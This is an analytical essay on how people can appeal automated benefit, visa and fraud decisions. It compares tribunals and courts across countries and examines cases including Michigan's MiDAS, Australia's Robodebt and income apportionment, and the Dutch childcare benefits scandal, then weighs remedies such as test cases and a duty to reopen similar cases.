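People who lose a benefit or a visa through an automated decision have recourse that is roughly comparable to a court appeal in law but usually worse in practice. They can usually challenge the decision, and the tribunal that hears them may have wider powers than an appeal court. But many of them never learn that they can appeal, have nobody to help them, or run out of money while they wait. Eric Loomis, by contrast, had a lawyer, a transcript of the judge's reasons and a hearing before his state's highest court, though he lost his case.

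### The same refusal in eleven legal systems

The broadest evidence on the law comes from a 2026 issue of the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. Researchers wrote seven hypothetical cases and asked experts how courts and agencies in their own legal systems would handle each one (Ferrari Zumbini, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, 2026). The experts covered eight European countries, the European Union, China and the United States. Their answers are mostly predictions, since few courts have decided cases like these.

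In the first case, a restaurant owner called Mrs. Ratatouille applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. She fills in every field, and the platform displays a message that she isn't eligible. The message gives no reason, and she can't correct the form or submit it again. When she asks the responsible office, the staff say the blocked application counts as a formal refusal.

Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, and the experts on the other nine legal systems all thought a woman could challenge an automated refusal. Most also thought her rights would be much the same whether the software applied fixed rules or used machine learning, though the Italian and EU contributors expected machine learning to be harder for a court to review. Ferrari Zumbini concludes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that none of the legal systems exempts automated decisions from court review.

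The experts disagreed more about what Mrs. Ratatouille could win. An Austrian court would have to establish the facts itself and decide whether she should get the bonus. A German court could award it directly if she qualified. If the agency still had discretion, the court would order a new decision, this time without the algorithm. In France the refusal would be void simply because the agency had not told her that an algorithm was involved. The French rule helps people who can't find the error in their case, but voiding the refusal would not by itself give her the bonus.

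A restaurant owner challenging an automated refusal would have the most trouble in the United States. Before a federal court considered whether the refusal was wrong, she would have to show an injury that the court recognized. In 2021 a federal court dismissed the claim of a man who said a computer error at the tax agency had cost him his pandemic stimulus payment, because it did not consider losing the payment a sufficient injury. The American contributors thought the ruling might reflect special features of tax law, so the restaurant owner could do better. They also warned that the Trump administration might argue that agencies have to notify only government auditors about their use of AI.

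Mrs. Ratatouille might also have to sue to find out why the platform refused her. British law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although the British expert thought fairness would require them here. In Germany the missing reasons would make the refusal defective, but the agency could still supply them during the court case. German courts also don't require an agency to hear an applicant before refusing a new benefit, reasoning that she has no existing right to lose. Her question to the office would not count as an appeal under German law, so she could easily miss the deadline while believing she had already complained.

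Conticelli says in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that the case grew out of a Dutch example, and the Dutch experts describe a very similar dispute. In 2020 a man in Amsterdam applied for pandemic support on a digital form, which stopped him with a message that his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that a screenshot of this message was not a decision, which would have left him with nothing to appeal. The District Court of Amsterdam disagreed in May 2022. It took him about two years to establish that he had received a decision, which someone who loses in court does not have to prove before appealing.

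The sharpest differences concerned access to the software. Another invented case involves Caius, a teacher whom a recruitment algorithm treats worse than lower-ranked colleagues. It is based on a 2015 Italian hiring plan that sent some highly ranked teachers to schools far from home while giving some lower-ranked teachers their first choice. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the assignments because the authorities had not published the criteria and nobody had meaningfully supervised the results.

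In Estonia, Caius, a teacher who wants a job near home, could go online and read the source code of the algorithm that assigned his post. In China he would probably get the criteria and their weights but not the code. Zußner (2026) writes in *Case 3* that an Austrian court could not make the authority hand over the code, but would have to justify its own decision rather than simply adopt the algorithm's answer. If the court could not explain why Caius did worse than his competitors, it would have to replace the assignment. That would probably help him more than seeing the code.

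A country's legal protections can also differ greatly from what people get in practice. Chinese law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision and reject one made without human involvement. Yet Ferrari Zumbini reports no case in which a Chinese citizen obtained information in court about an algorithm that a public authority used. In Henan province, officials changed people's health codes from green to red to stop them from traveling to a demonstration.

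Ferrari Zumbini lists five conditions for an effective appeal. People must know that an algorithm made the decision and be able to get the information they need to challenge it. Judges need technical expertise, and court procedures must be able to handle technical evidence and trade secrets. Finally, the court must be able to grant a suitable remedy. The list is useful for lawyers, but it omits time and money, which matter at least as much to someone whose income has just stopped.

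### The two kinds of appeal side by side

The details vary by country and program, but the typical differences look like this:

| | Appeal from a court's decision | Challenge to a benefits or visa decision |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The loser has usually taken part in the case | A letter or a message on a screen, which some people never see |
| Reasons | Usually on the record | Often brief or generic |
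| Legal help | Often free for criminal defendants, rarely for civil litigants | Rarely free; many people represent themselves |
| Independence | Judges | Often agency staff first, then a tribunal or court |
| Effect of the decision meanwhile | A prison sentence usually continues; a court can often suspend an order to pay money | Varies; some programs keep paying, others stop or start collecting a debt |
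| New evidence | Rarely | Usually, except on judicial review |
| Waiting time | Often a year or more | In Australia, a median of 10 weeks for social security and 94 weeks for protection visas |
| Power to substitute a decision | Sometimes | Yes for a merits tribunal, rarely for a court on judicial review |

A criminal appeal is a demanding standard of comparison, because courts give defendants extra protection when the state wants to imprison them. Most benefits disputes are more like civil appeals, where litigants also often lack a free lawyer and wait a long time.

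But even a civil litigant has normally had a hearing before the appeal, at which a judge listened to both sides, so the higher court only has to check what the judge did. Someone like Mrs. Ratatouille has had no hearing, so her appeal is the first time anyone listens to her. A review limited to the papers may be enough after a trial, but it is much less adequate after a decision based on a web form.

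### What a tribunal can do that a court can't

Supporters of tribunals can fairly say that many people are better off there than in court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes Australia's tribunal as cheaper, faster and more accessible than a court. A welfare claimant can bring a payslip the agency never saw and get a new decision that binds the agency. Loomis, by contrast, could not ask the Wisconsin Supreme Court to consider new evidence and resentence him.

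The tribunal is also quick in welfare cases. The median case against the benefits agency took 16 weeks in 2023–24, and the Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload Report* (2026) gives a median of 10 weeks for social security cases in July 2026, with 98 percent finished within a year. National Legal Aid (2025), which represents Australia's legal aid commissions, wants to keep two rounds of tribunal review for these cases because the first is informal and non-adversarial and has in the past taken about nine weeks on average. A claimant who loses the first round can try again in the second, and few courts offer anything as convenient.

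Visa applicants have a much worse time. The median for cases against the Department of Home Affairs was 127 weeks in 2023–24, and the newer figures differ widely by type of case:

| Type of case, July 2026 | Median wait | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Social security | 10 weeks | 24% |
| Disability insurance (NDIS) | 31 weeks | 70% |
| Visitor, bridging and other visas | 35 weeks | 14% |
| Study visas | 70 weeks | 48% |
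| Protection visas | 94 weeks | 8% |
| Family and partner visas | 116 weeks | 71% |

The row for family and partner visas is the most troubling. Most of these applicants had the decision changed, but only after a median of more than two years. A changed decision doesn't prove that the department made a mistake, since a couple can add evidence as their relationship continues. The figures also mix human and automated decisions, so they reflect the quality of the recourse rather than of any software.

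Migration applicants often wait the longest for a review and pay the most. Social security claimants pay nothing, while a migration review has cost A$3,727 since July 2026, according to the Law Society of Tasmania's *Administrative Review Tribunal annual increase in fees*.

The tribunal had 133,745 cases on hand at the end of July and finished 7,361 that month. At that pace it would need about 18 months to clear them, even if nobody filed another. Parliament responded with a February 2026 law that allows the tribunal to decide more cases on written submissions. Lawyers Weekly's *New laws give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings* quotes the Attorney-General's office as calling oral hearings "time- and resource-intensive." That is true, and holding fewer of them should reduce the backlog. But an applicant who never spoke to the official who refused the visa may then never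 speak to the reviewer either, and would lose one of the main advantages of a tribunal.

Britain's tribunals have a similar problem, with 860,000 open cases at the end of March 2026, 16 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026). Over that year, social security and child support appeals rose by 10 percent, while the tribunals completed 14 percent fewer of them.

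### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan offered a sound appeal to people who didn't know they needed it. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the software flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency demanded repayments of roughly five times the benefits it had paid and took money from people's paychecks and tax refunds.

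People accused of fraud could appeal, and those who did usually won. Only 8 percent of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to the state's Auditor General (Michigan Public, 2016). The Auditor General also found that the agency had never notified many of the accused, some of whom presumably had no sign of the accusation until their paychecks shrank.

Even a successful appeal did not always end the state's demand for money. Blanche Jackson won hers, but the state still said she owed $4,000. Overturning a fraud finding may leave in place a claim that the agency overpaid by mistake, which must feel much like losing to the person who appealed.

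The agency later reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 28,000 or so. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 of these it reviewed, or 47.5 percent. Staff involvement seems to have helped, unless the staff simply got different kinds of cases, but the agency still overturned nearly half of the findings.

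In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had averaged the person's quarterly wages, a method similar to Robodebt's. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging makes it look as if she earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when she truthfully reported no wages. A payslip would clear her, but she would have to know about the accusation to send one.

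WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not challenged and reversed about 44,000 of them. The lack of an appeal was therefore a very poor sign that a decision was right, although Sam Rae, the Australian minister, treated a lack of appeals as a good sign when he defended the home care tool.

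### Eight years in court

Grant Bauserman and two others who had been accused also sued for damages in a 2015 class action, arguing that the agency had taken their property without due process. The state disputed whether they had sued in time. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue, but only for people whose money the state first collected on or after March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

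In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the remaining claimants could seek money from the state for violating its constitution. The two sides then settled for $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal costs.

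The lawsuit established that the state could owe damages for this kind of harm and paid more than a refund, which no benefits appeal could have done. But it reached only about 3,000 people, while the agency's own review reversed 44,000 findings and led to $20.8 million in refunds. For most of the accused, the remedy that mattered was this review, which the agency eventually agreed to under heavy public pressure, rather than a ruling by a court or tribunal.

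Michigan has since returned to automation in another program. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state now uses AI in processing food aid applications, aiming to reduce errors.

### When the appeal can't reach the problem

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care for people with severe disabilities, which nurses had previously set using their own judgment. Many people lost hours of help with eating, washing and getting out of bed. They could contest their own results at a hearing. The hearing could correct a wrong answer in a person's assessment, but it gave them little chance to examine how the software turned everyone's answers into hours.

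Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and the litigation exposed errors in the software, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy. The claimants won in state court largely because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the new method before adopting it. They did not have to prove how many hours of care each person should have received. The victory depended on lawyers who could spend years on the case and question the people behind the algorithm, and an applicant alone at a hearing has no such help.

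South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays a few hundred rand a month to adults with almost no income, and software checks applicants against government databases and bank records. People had to apply online and, if the software refused them, appeal online as well. This limited access to the appeal, since applicants may not be able to afford a phone or data. The appeal also gave them no real chance to submit new evidence, such as an explanation that a deposit was a loan from a relative, so a person could complete every step and get only the same check on the same data.

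In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the grant's rules unlawfully shut out eligible people, partly because the process was online only. The government appealed, and judges heard the appeal in August 2026, 19 months after the ruling. South African law normally suspends a ruling while an appeal is pending, so the government could keep its rules in place during its appeal, whereas applicants had to go without the grant while they contested a refusal.

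Medicare, the American health program for older and disabled people, creates a different obstacle in its WISeR pilot. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, before Medicare pays for them. Under the pilot's rules, only a human clinician can refuse a request. A doctor can ask to discuss a refusal with the reviewer and can resubmit the request as often as necessary. These rights are useful, and using them is probably faster than going to a tribunal.

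But no one can appeal the refusal itself. To reach Medicare's formal appeals, the doctor has to provide the treatment anyway, send in the claim and have Medicare deny it. The appeal then has five levels, from the contractor that handles the claims to a federal court. But someone has to risk the cost of the treatment to start the process, and a patient whose doctor won't take that risk has no treatment and nothing to appeal. The companies also earn a share of the money they save Medicare, a financial interest in the outcome that would disqualify a judge.

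### A visa holder who had already won

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of "Mr. D", a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. The Department of Home Affairs refused him a protection visa, and he applied to the tribunal. The tribunal assigned his case and his family's to different divisions and turned down his request to hear them together. The case involved no secret formula and hardly any dispute about the facts.

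The first division ruled for Mr. D and told the department to reconsider his application. Three months later the second division noted that it had no jurisdiction over him, because the first had already dealt with his case. Department staff recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason for it, so their computer system processed his case as if he had never made a valid application for review. In October 2023 it automatically canceled the bridging visa that let him stay in the country while he waited.

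Mr. D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. Staff told Mr. D to apply again. They rejected his first new application on the mistaken ground that he had no visa application pending, and the second because the department itself had not revoked the cancellation. When he complained, the department replied that "once a decision had been made on an application it cannot be reviewed," and told him to stop complaining about it. By then his employer had suspended him, and his family went more than two months without an income. The department finally granted his third application and wrote that it trusted this resolved the matter.

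The software applied its rule to an incomplete record. The harm lasted because people who had the tribunal's decision didn't compare it with what the computer had done. Courts also make clerical errors, but they usually have a simple procedure for correcting one on request, whereas Mr. D had to keep applying for a visa he should never have lost.

The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department accepted all six of his recommendations, including an apology, a review of its safeguards and information about a compensation scheme it had not mentioned to Mr. D. The case shows that winning before a tribunal is not enough if the agency's records don't reflect the tribunal's decision, though a single case can't show how often such errors happen.

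### How many wrong decisions an appeal corrects

Published figures usually show how many appeals succeed. In Britain, for example, claimants won 58 percent of the benefit appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly October to December 2025*. This success rate can look reassuring, but it leaves out everyone who didn't appeal, and they can easily outnumber those who did.

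Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 100 of them appeal and 60 win, the tribunal has decided most of those appeals correctly, but 940 of the 1,000 errors still stand. The table shows what different improvements would achieve (all the numbers are invented):

| | People who appeal | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting point | 100 | 60 | 940 |
| The tribunal gets better, and 90 percent win | 100 | 90 | 910 |
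| Twice as many people appeal | 200 | 120 | 880 |
| The agency rechecks every refusal and finds half of the errors | 100 or fewer | At least 500 | 500 or fewer |

Making the tribunal nearly perfect helps 30 more people, while getting another 100 people to appeal helps 60 more, even if the tribunal doesn't improve. Clearer letters, free advice and continued payments during the appeal may therefore do more good than a better-qualified reviewer. Rechecking every refusal, even with mediocre accuracy, helps far more people than either change, but the agency has to spend staff time on refusals that were correct.

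The success rate of appeals can also hide how many wrongful refusals stand. If another 150 people, whose refusals were correct, appeal and lose, the tribunal changes 60 of 250 decisions, or 24 percent, which happens to match the rate for social security cases in Australia in July 2026. An official could accurately say that the tribunal leaves about three-quarters of the appealed decisions unchanged, even though 94 percent of the agency's wrongful refusals are still in force.

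Nobody knows the true numbers for most programs because finding them would require checking a sample of unappealed decisions. Michigan did this only after a scandal. An agency could do it every year at modest cost by having experienced staff re-decide a few hundred randomly chosen refusals without seeing the software's answer.

Court appeals also leave some errors uncorrected. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, which leave little room for an appeal, and many people who lose a small civil claim can't afford to continue. But the parties in court can usually test each other's evidence before the judge decides, so courts don't rely on appeals alone. An agency that automates its first decision gives up some of that earlier protection and has to correct more errors on appeal. If it wrongly refuses 1,000 people and only 100 of them appeal, even a tribunal that never made a mistake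 would leave 900 errors in place.

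## Whether a successful appeal corrects the system

Agencies could fix many of the errors that nobody appeals if they applied each tribunal ruling to everyone in the same position. Software should make this easier, because one ruling against a program's method can expose thousands of wrong decisions, but someone at the agency still has to read the ruling and act on it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government lost hundreds of cases on the same point but kept using the same method.

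### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australians who work while on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and Centrelink, the government's benefits office, reduces their payments accordingly. From July 2015, software compared these reports with tax records, which showed how much an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a year, but not in each fortnight. The software therefore divided the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and looked for people whose average was higher than the income they had reported.

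Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$13,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. The software divides A$13,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and gets A$500 for each, including the 13 in which she had no job. If each dollar above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rule), Centrelink appears to have overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600, although she owes nothing. A 10 percent "recovery fee" brings the demand to A$2,860.

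The program worked as its designers intended, but they had made a legal mistake, because the statute based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The government's own lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked employers for details (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the average themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

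### Hundreds of rulings, no change

Anyone who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which at the time reviewed such decisions on their merits. In that speech, Kyrou, then the tribunal's president, said its members had questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted averaging in about 114. The government therefore lost roughly four in five of these cases.

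In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the clearest rulings, holding that averaged tax data could not prove a debt in law. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. Its written submissions skipped two of the questions, and nobody from the department attended.

The department could have appealed or stopped averaging, but it did neither. Its lawyers reviewed rulings like Carney's and found no legal error to appeal. If they were right, averaging was unlawful and the department should have stopped. It justified continuing on the ground that some tribunal members still accepted the method. Kyrou recounts that in May 2018 someone recommended against challenging a ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena."

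The tribunal did not publish first-round decisions in welfare cases, so later claimants could not cite Carney's ruling. The department did not mention it to the tribunal members who heard later cases, and few people inside the department seem to have studied it. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission into the scheme that she had never read a 2017 ruling that Robodebts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

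The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, in a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, that neither department involved had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, identifying legal principles in them or raising important ones with senior staff. The lack of such a system explains much, but not the 2018 recommendation, whose author understood the ruling's importance well enough to want it kept quiet.

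Deanna Amato's court case ended the scheme. Madeleine Masterton had also challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, but the government reduced it to zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. In September 2019, the government's most senior legal adviser warned that aspects of averaging broke the law. On November 27, the government agreed to court declarations that Amato's debt was invalid, 32 months after Carney had reached the same conclusion.

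In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that the government could have avoided all the hardship if it had "paid heed" to the tribunal or appealed its decisions. He counted about 29 tribunal decisions against the government by the end of May 2017.

### The bill

The government withdrew debts of about A$1.763 billion that it had claimed from some 433,000 people, and promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected. Victims also brought a class action, which the two sides agreed to settle for A$112 million in November 2020. The court approved the settlement in June 2021. About 394,000 people were to share the money, with an average of less than A$300 each. Another 202,000 members of the class got nothing because the government had calculated their debts from payslips or bank statements.

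In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and said that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of them new to the victims' lawyers. These supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. In June 2026 the court set aside the 2021 orders and approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first, including A$475 million in compensation (Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026)). Most people from whom the government took money can receive A$1,750 without proving a loss, or can try to prove a larger loss. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, more than 11 years after Carney's ruling.

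The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in early 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offense.

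The finding about Wilson matters most to anyone who hopes an ombudsman will find problems that an appeal misses. In April 2017, weeks after Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the legislation. The department kept averaging for another two and a half years.

### When the highest court agrees with the agency

Robodebt would have ended sooner if the department had followed the tribunal's rulings. In the Netherlands, by contrast, when parents appealed against demands to repay childcare benefits, the highest court for these disputes sided with the agency.

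The Dutch tax authority paid the childcare benefit in advance, and parents later had to prove what they had spent, including their own contribution. If some of the proof was missing, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Suppose a family had childcare costs of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000, but could prove payments of only €11,500. The family would owe about €420 under a proportionate rule, but the full €10,000 under the authority's rule.

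From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator later found this use of nationality discriminatory. An appeal against a repayment demand was unlikely to reveal the discrimination, because the court examined the family's receipts rather than the reason an official had asked for them.

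The Council of State's judicial division upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. The statute made parents liable for the full amount of any repayment demand, and the judges took this to mean that the authority could not ask for less. The families who appealed had independent judges and written reasons, which are much of what a fair appeal requires, but each loss strengthened the authority's position in later cases.

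On October 23, 2019, the judges reversed themselves and held that the authority could base the benefit on the costs a parent had proved, and could reclaim less if full repayment would be disproportionate. The relevant wording of the statute had not changed, but by then the judges had seen the rule's severe financial effects in case after case, the national ombudsman had criticized the authority's treatment of parents, and journalists and members of parliament were pressing for answers.

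A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administrative courts had helped keep the harsh practice going, and the cabinet resigned over the affair the following month. In November 2021 the division published a review of its own rulings and admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Its president apologized to the parents.

Even the change of mind in 2019 did not automatically help families whose cases were already closed. The government had to set up a separate compensation program, and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim.

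### Australia after Robodebt

The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted in the Royal Commission's report. A year and a half after that report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four agencies learned from tribunal rulings. Only two, the workers' compensation agency Comcare and the disability insurance agency, had an agency-wide approach to doing so. Others often left the work to in-house lawyers, sent documents to the tribunal without attending the hearing, and learned little from cases they settled. The Ombudsman wanted senior executives to get quarterly reports on the rulings, including how often the tribunal overturned the agency's decisions.

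#### Jobseekers and a changed law

Australian jobseekers have to attend appointments and look for work, and those who repeatedly fail to do so without a good excuse can lose their payments. In April 2022, a new law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel payments, but software kept canceling them automatically until July 2024. This happened to 964 people, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025).

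The employment department's secretary paused the cancellations on July 4, 2024, but the automated system then cancelled 45 more people's payments (Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025)). Department staff briefed the Ombudsman in late November 2024. He found the cancellations unlawful. He also found that the department had still not created protections for automated decisions that Parliament had required in 2022 (Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025)).

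The two agencies responsible accepted the Ombudsman's seven recommendations, and in December 2025 the employment department also accepted those addressed to it in a second report, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). This went better than Robodebt because the department reported its own mistake, but it took more than two years to notice that the software no longer matched the law. A routine test after the 2022 change should have revealed the mismatch.

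#### The ruling that a department declined to follow

Income apportionment resembles averaging on a smaller scale. When someone's pay covered days in two benefit fortnights and nothing showed which days they had worked, Centrelink spread the pay evenly over the days, although the law did not allow this. In a worked example from the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), the method creates an apparent overpayment of A$62.70 over four weeks. Centrelink used it for about 30 years, and it may have affected more than 3 million people's debts, totalling A$4.4 billion. It also affected criminal cases, and two people convicted in such cases were still serving custodial sentences in November 2023.

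In this case, several tribunal rulings in early 2021, along with questions in the Senate, alerted the government to the problem, and the Department of Social Services sought outside legal advice that March. But the public did not learn that the practice was unlawful until the Ombudsman announced it in August 2023.

The department then had to find a lawful way to recalculate the debts, which led to a second dispute. Matthew Chaplin had worked at a grocery store while receiving a youth benefit and had reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. Centrelink claimed A$911.98 from him. His payslips did not show which days he had worked. In August 2024 a tribunal panel that included Kyrou reduced the debt to A$806.16, but its interpretation of the law cast doubt on the department's new method. In October the department announced that it would apply its own interpretation to everyone else.

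Chaplin, rather than the department, took the question to court. The department paused work on affected debts during the case and won in the Federal Court in July 2025. In June 2026 the High Court of Australia also ruled for the department, unanimously, in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). The justices held that if officials could not tell when Chaplin had earned his pay, they had to count it in the fortnight he received it. The department had therefore been right about the law when it declined to follow the tribunal, but settling a debt of less than A$1,000 took nearly seven years from Centrelink's demand.

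By then the Australian Parliament's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) had made past use of apportionment lawful, but not the averaging in Robodebt. The Act also created a compensation scheme that pays up to A$600 for each affected debt. The median affected debt was A$330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, and a debt of that size qualifies for A$200. People have until January 29, 2027, to apply, and those who accept a payment give up the right to sue (TasCOSS's *Australian Government*).

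The government had considered waiving or recalculating every affected debt. It argued that recalculation would cost billions and barely change most debts. The second claim is hard to check because officials who sampled old files could recalculate only a minority of the debts. Most of those they did recalculate became smaller. The government also argued that the method must have been reasonable because it had gone "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades." But a recipient could hardly have noticed a A$62.70 error in a calculation that Centrelink's own staff had misunderstood for 30 years. Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected that the law denied people proper consideration of their cases.

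### The agencies' reply

In Australia, agencies are right to say that a tribunal decision settles one person's case and does not bind them in the next, because a merits tribunal does not set precedents as a court does. Its members sometimes disagree, as they did over averaging, and an agency can't follow two opposite rulings. It also would not be sensible for one member to rewrite the rules for millions of people, perhaps after a hearing that the agency did not attend.

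Chaplin's case is the best evidence for this reply. If the department had rebuilt its method around the tribunal's 2024 ruling, it would have had to undo the work a year later.

But the reply justifies only a temporary refusal. An agency can appeal a ruling it thinks is wrong, and if it thinks the ruling is right, it has no good reason to keep treating other people differently. During Robodebt, the department did not mention earlier rulings against it in later cases, and it never asked a court to settle the question. It handled apportionment better, because it announced its disagreement publicly and stopped pursuing affected debts while the courts decided. However, it still relied on a man with a debt of A$806.16, and the lawyers who represented him for free, to get the question answered.

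### Remedies that reach the other cases

#### Test cases

A test case is a dispute that both sides treat as a way to settle the law for many people. It is probably the quickest way to get a binding answer, and Australia's tax office has long had a formal program for such cases. The Ombudsman suggested that other agencies might create similar programs with their own budgets. But an agency that expects to lose can avoid a ruling by conceding the individual claim, as Masterton's case showed. A public program with published criteria would make this harder to do quietly. Courts could also agree to decide the legal question after the agency has dropped the individual debt, if thousands of similar debts remain.

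#### Stronger tribunals

Since October 2024 Australia's new Administrative Review Tribunal has had powers that Parliament designed with Robodebt in mind. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems and must publish decisions with important legal conclusions. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. It can also send a significant case to a panel of senior members. Other members generally have to consider the panel's ruling in similar cases.

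Kyrou believes these powers together would have been enough to stop Robodebt in 2017. Publication alone would have helped, since claimants could have cited Carney's ruling. The panel's decisions guide the tribunal's members but do not formally bind agencies, though Kyrou argued that an agency would in effect have to comply or appeal. The department's response to his own panel's ruling five months later, under the old tribunal's rules, suggests this may be optimistic. An agency can also settle a case before the senior panel decides it. The president's duty to report systemic problems is the more dependable safeguard because it doesn't require anyone to refuse a settlement.

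#### Class actions

Class actions can compensate people on a scale no tribunal can, but they are a poor way to stop a faulty system. Robodebt had been running for more than four years when its victims filed theirs, eight days before the government conceded Amato's case. A settlement can also leave the facts undisclosed. The victims only learned what officials had known because a new government set up a Royal Commission, and without it there would probably have been no further settlement after the first.

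#### Ombudsman investigations

The Ombudsman made the problem with apportionment public and found the jobseeker cancellations unlawful without anyone having to sue. In 2017, however, his office had relied partly on what officials chose to tell it. Investigators can rely less on officials' accounts by getting rulings against the agency directly from the tribunal, but an ombudsman can still only make recommendations.

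#### A duty to reopen similar cases

The remedy that would help the most people is a duty to find and correct every case with the same error. Australian law already contains part of this duty. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) explains that if the head of the department is satisfied that someone's benefit is higher or lower than the law provides, the rate must change. But officials won't be satisfied that a rate is wrong if they never check the file.

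Governments resist a wider duty because of the cost, and some limit it by statute. In Britain, when a test case shows that the benefits agency has misread the law, other claimants generally cannot get arrears for the period before the ruling. The rule protects the budget, but it also lets an agency save money by leaving a mistake uncorrected.

The cost objection is partly right in the case of apportionment, since nobody can accurately recalculate a debt from 1995 without the payslips. The objection is much weaker when the error is recent and the software can list everyone affected. A workable rule might give an agency 90 days after a tribunal rejects its method, rather than its facts, either to appeal or to stop using the method and start reviewing similar cases. The agency would have to suspend collection from everyone affected in the meantime. If it then won, it could resume collection,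 as the Department of Social Services did after its victory in July 2025 (Department of Social Services, *Update Secretary's public statement income apportionment*, 2025). If this rule had applied to Carney's decision, the department would have had to defend averaging in court or start giving it up by mid-2017.
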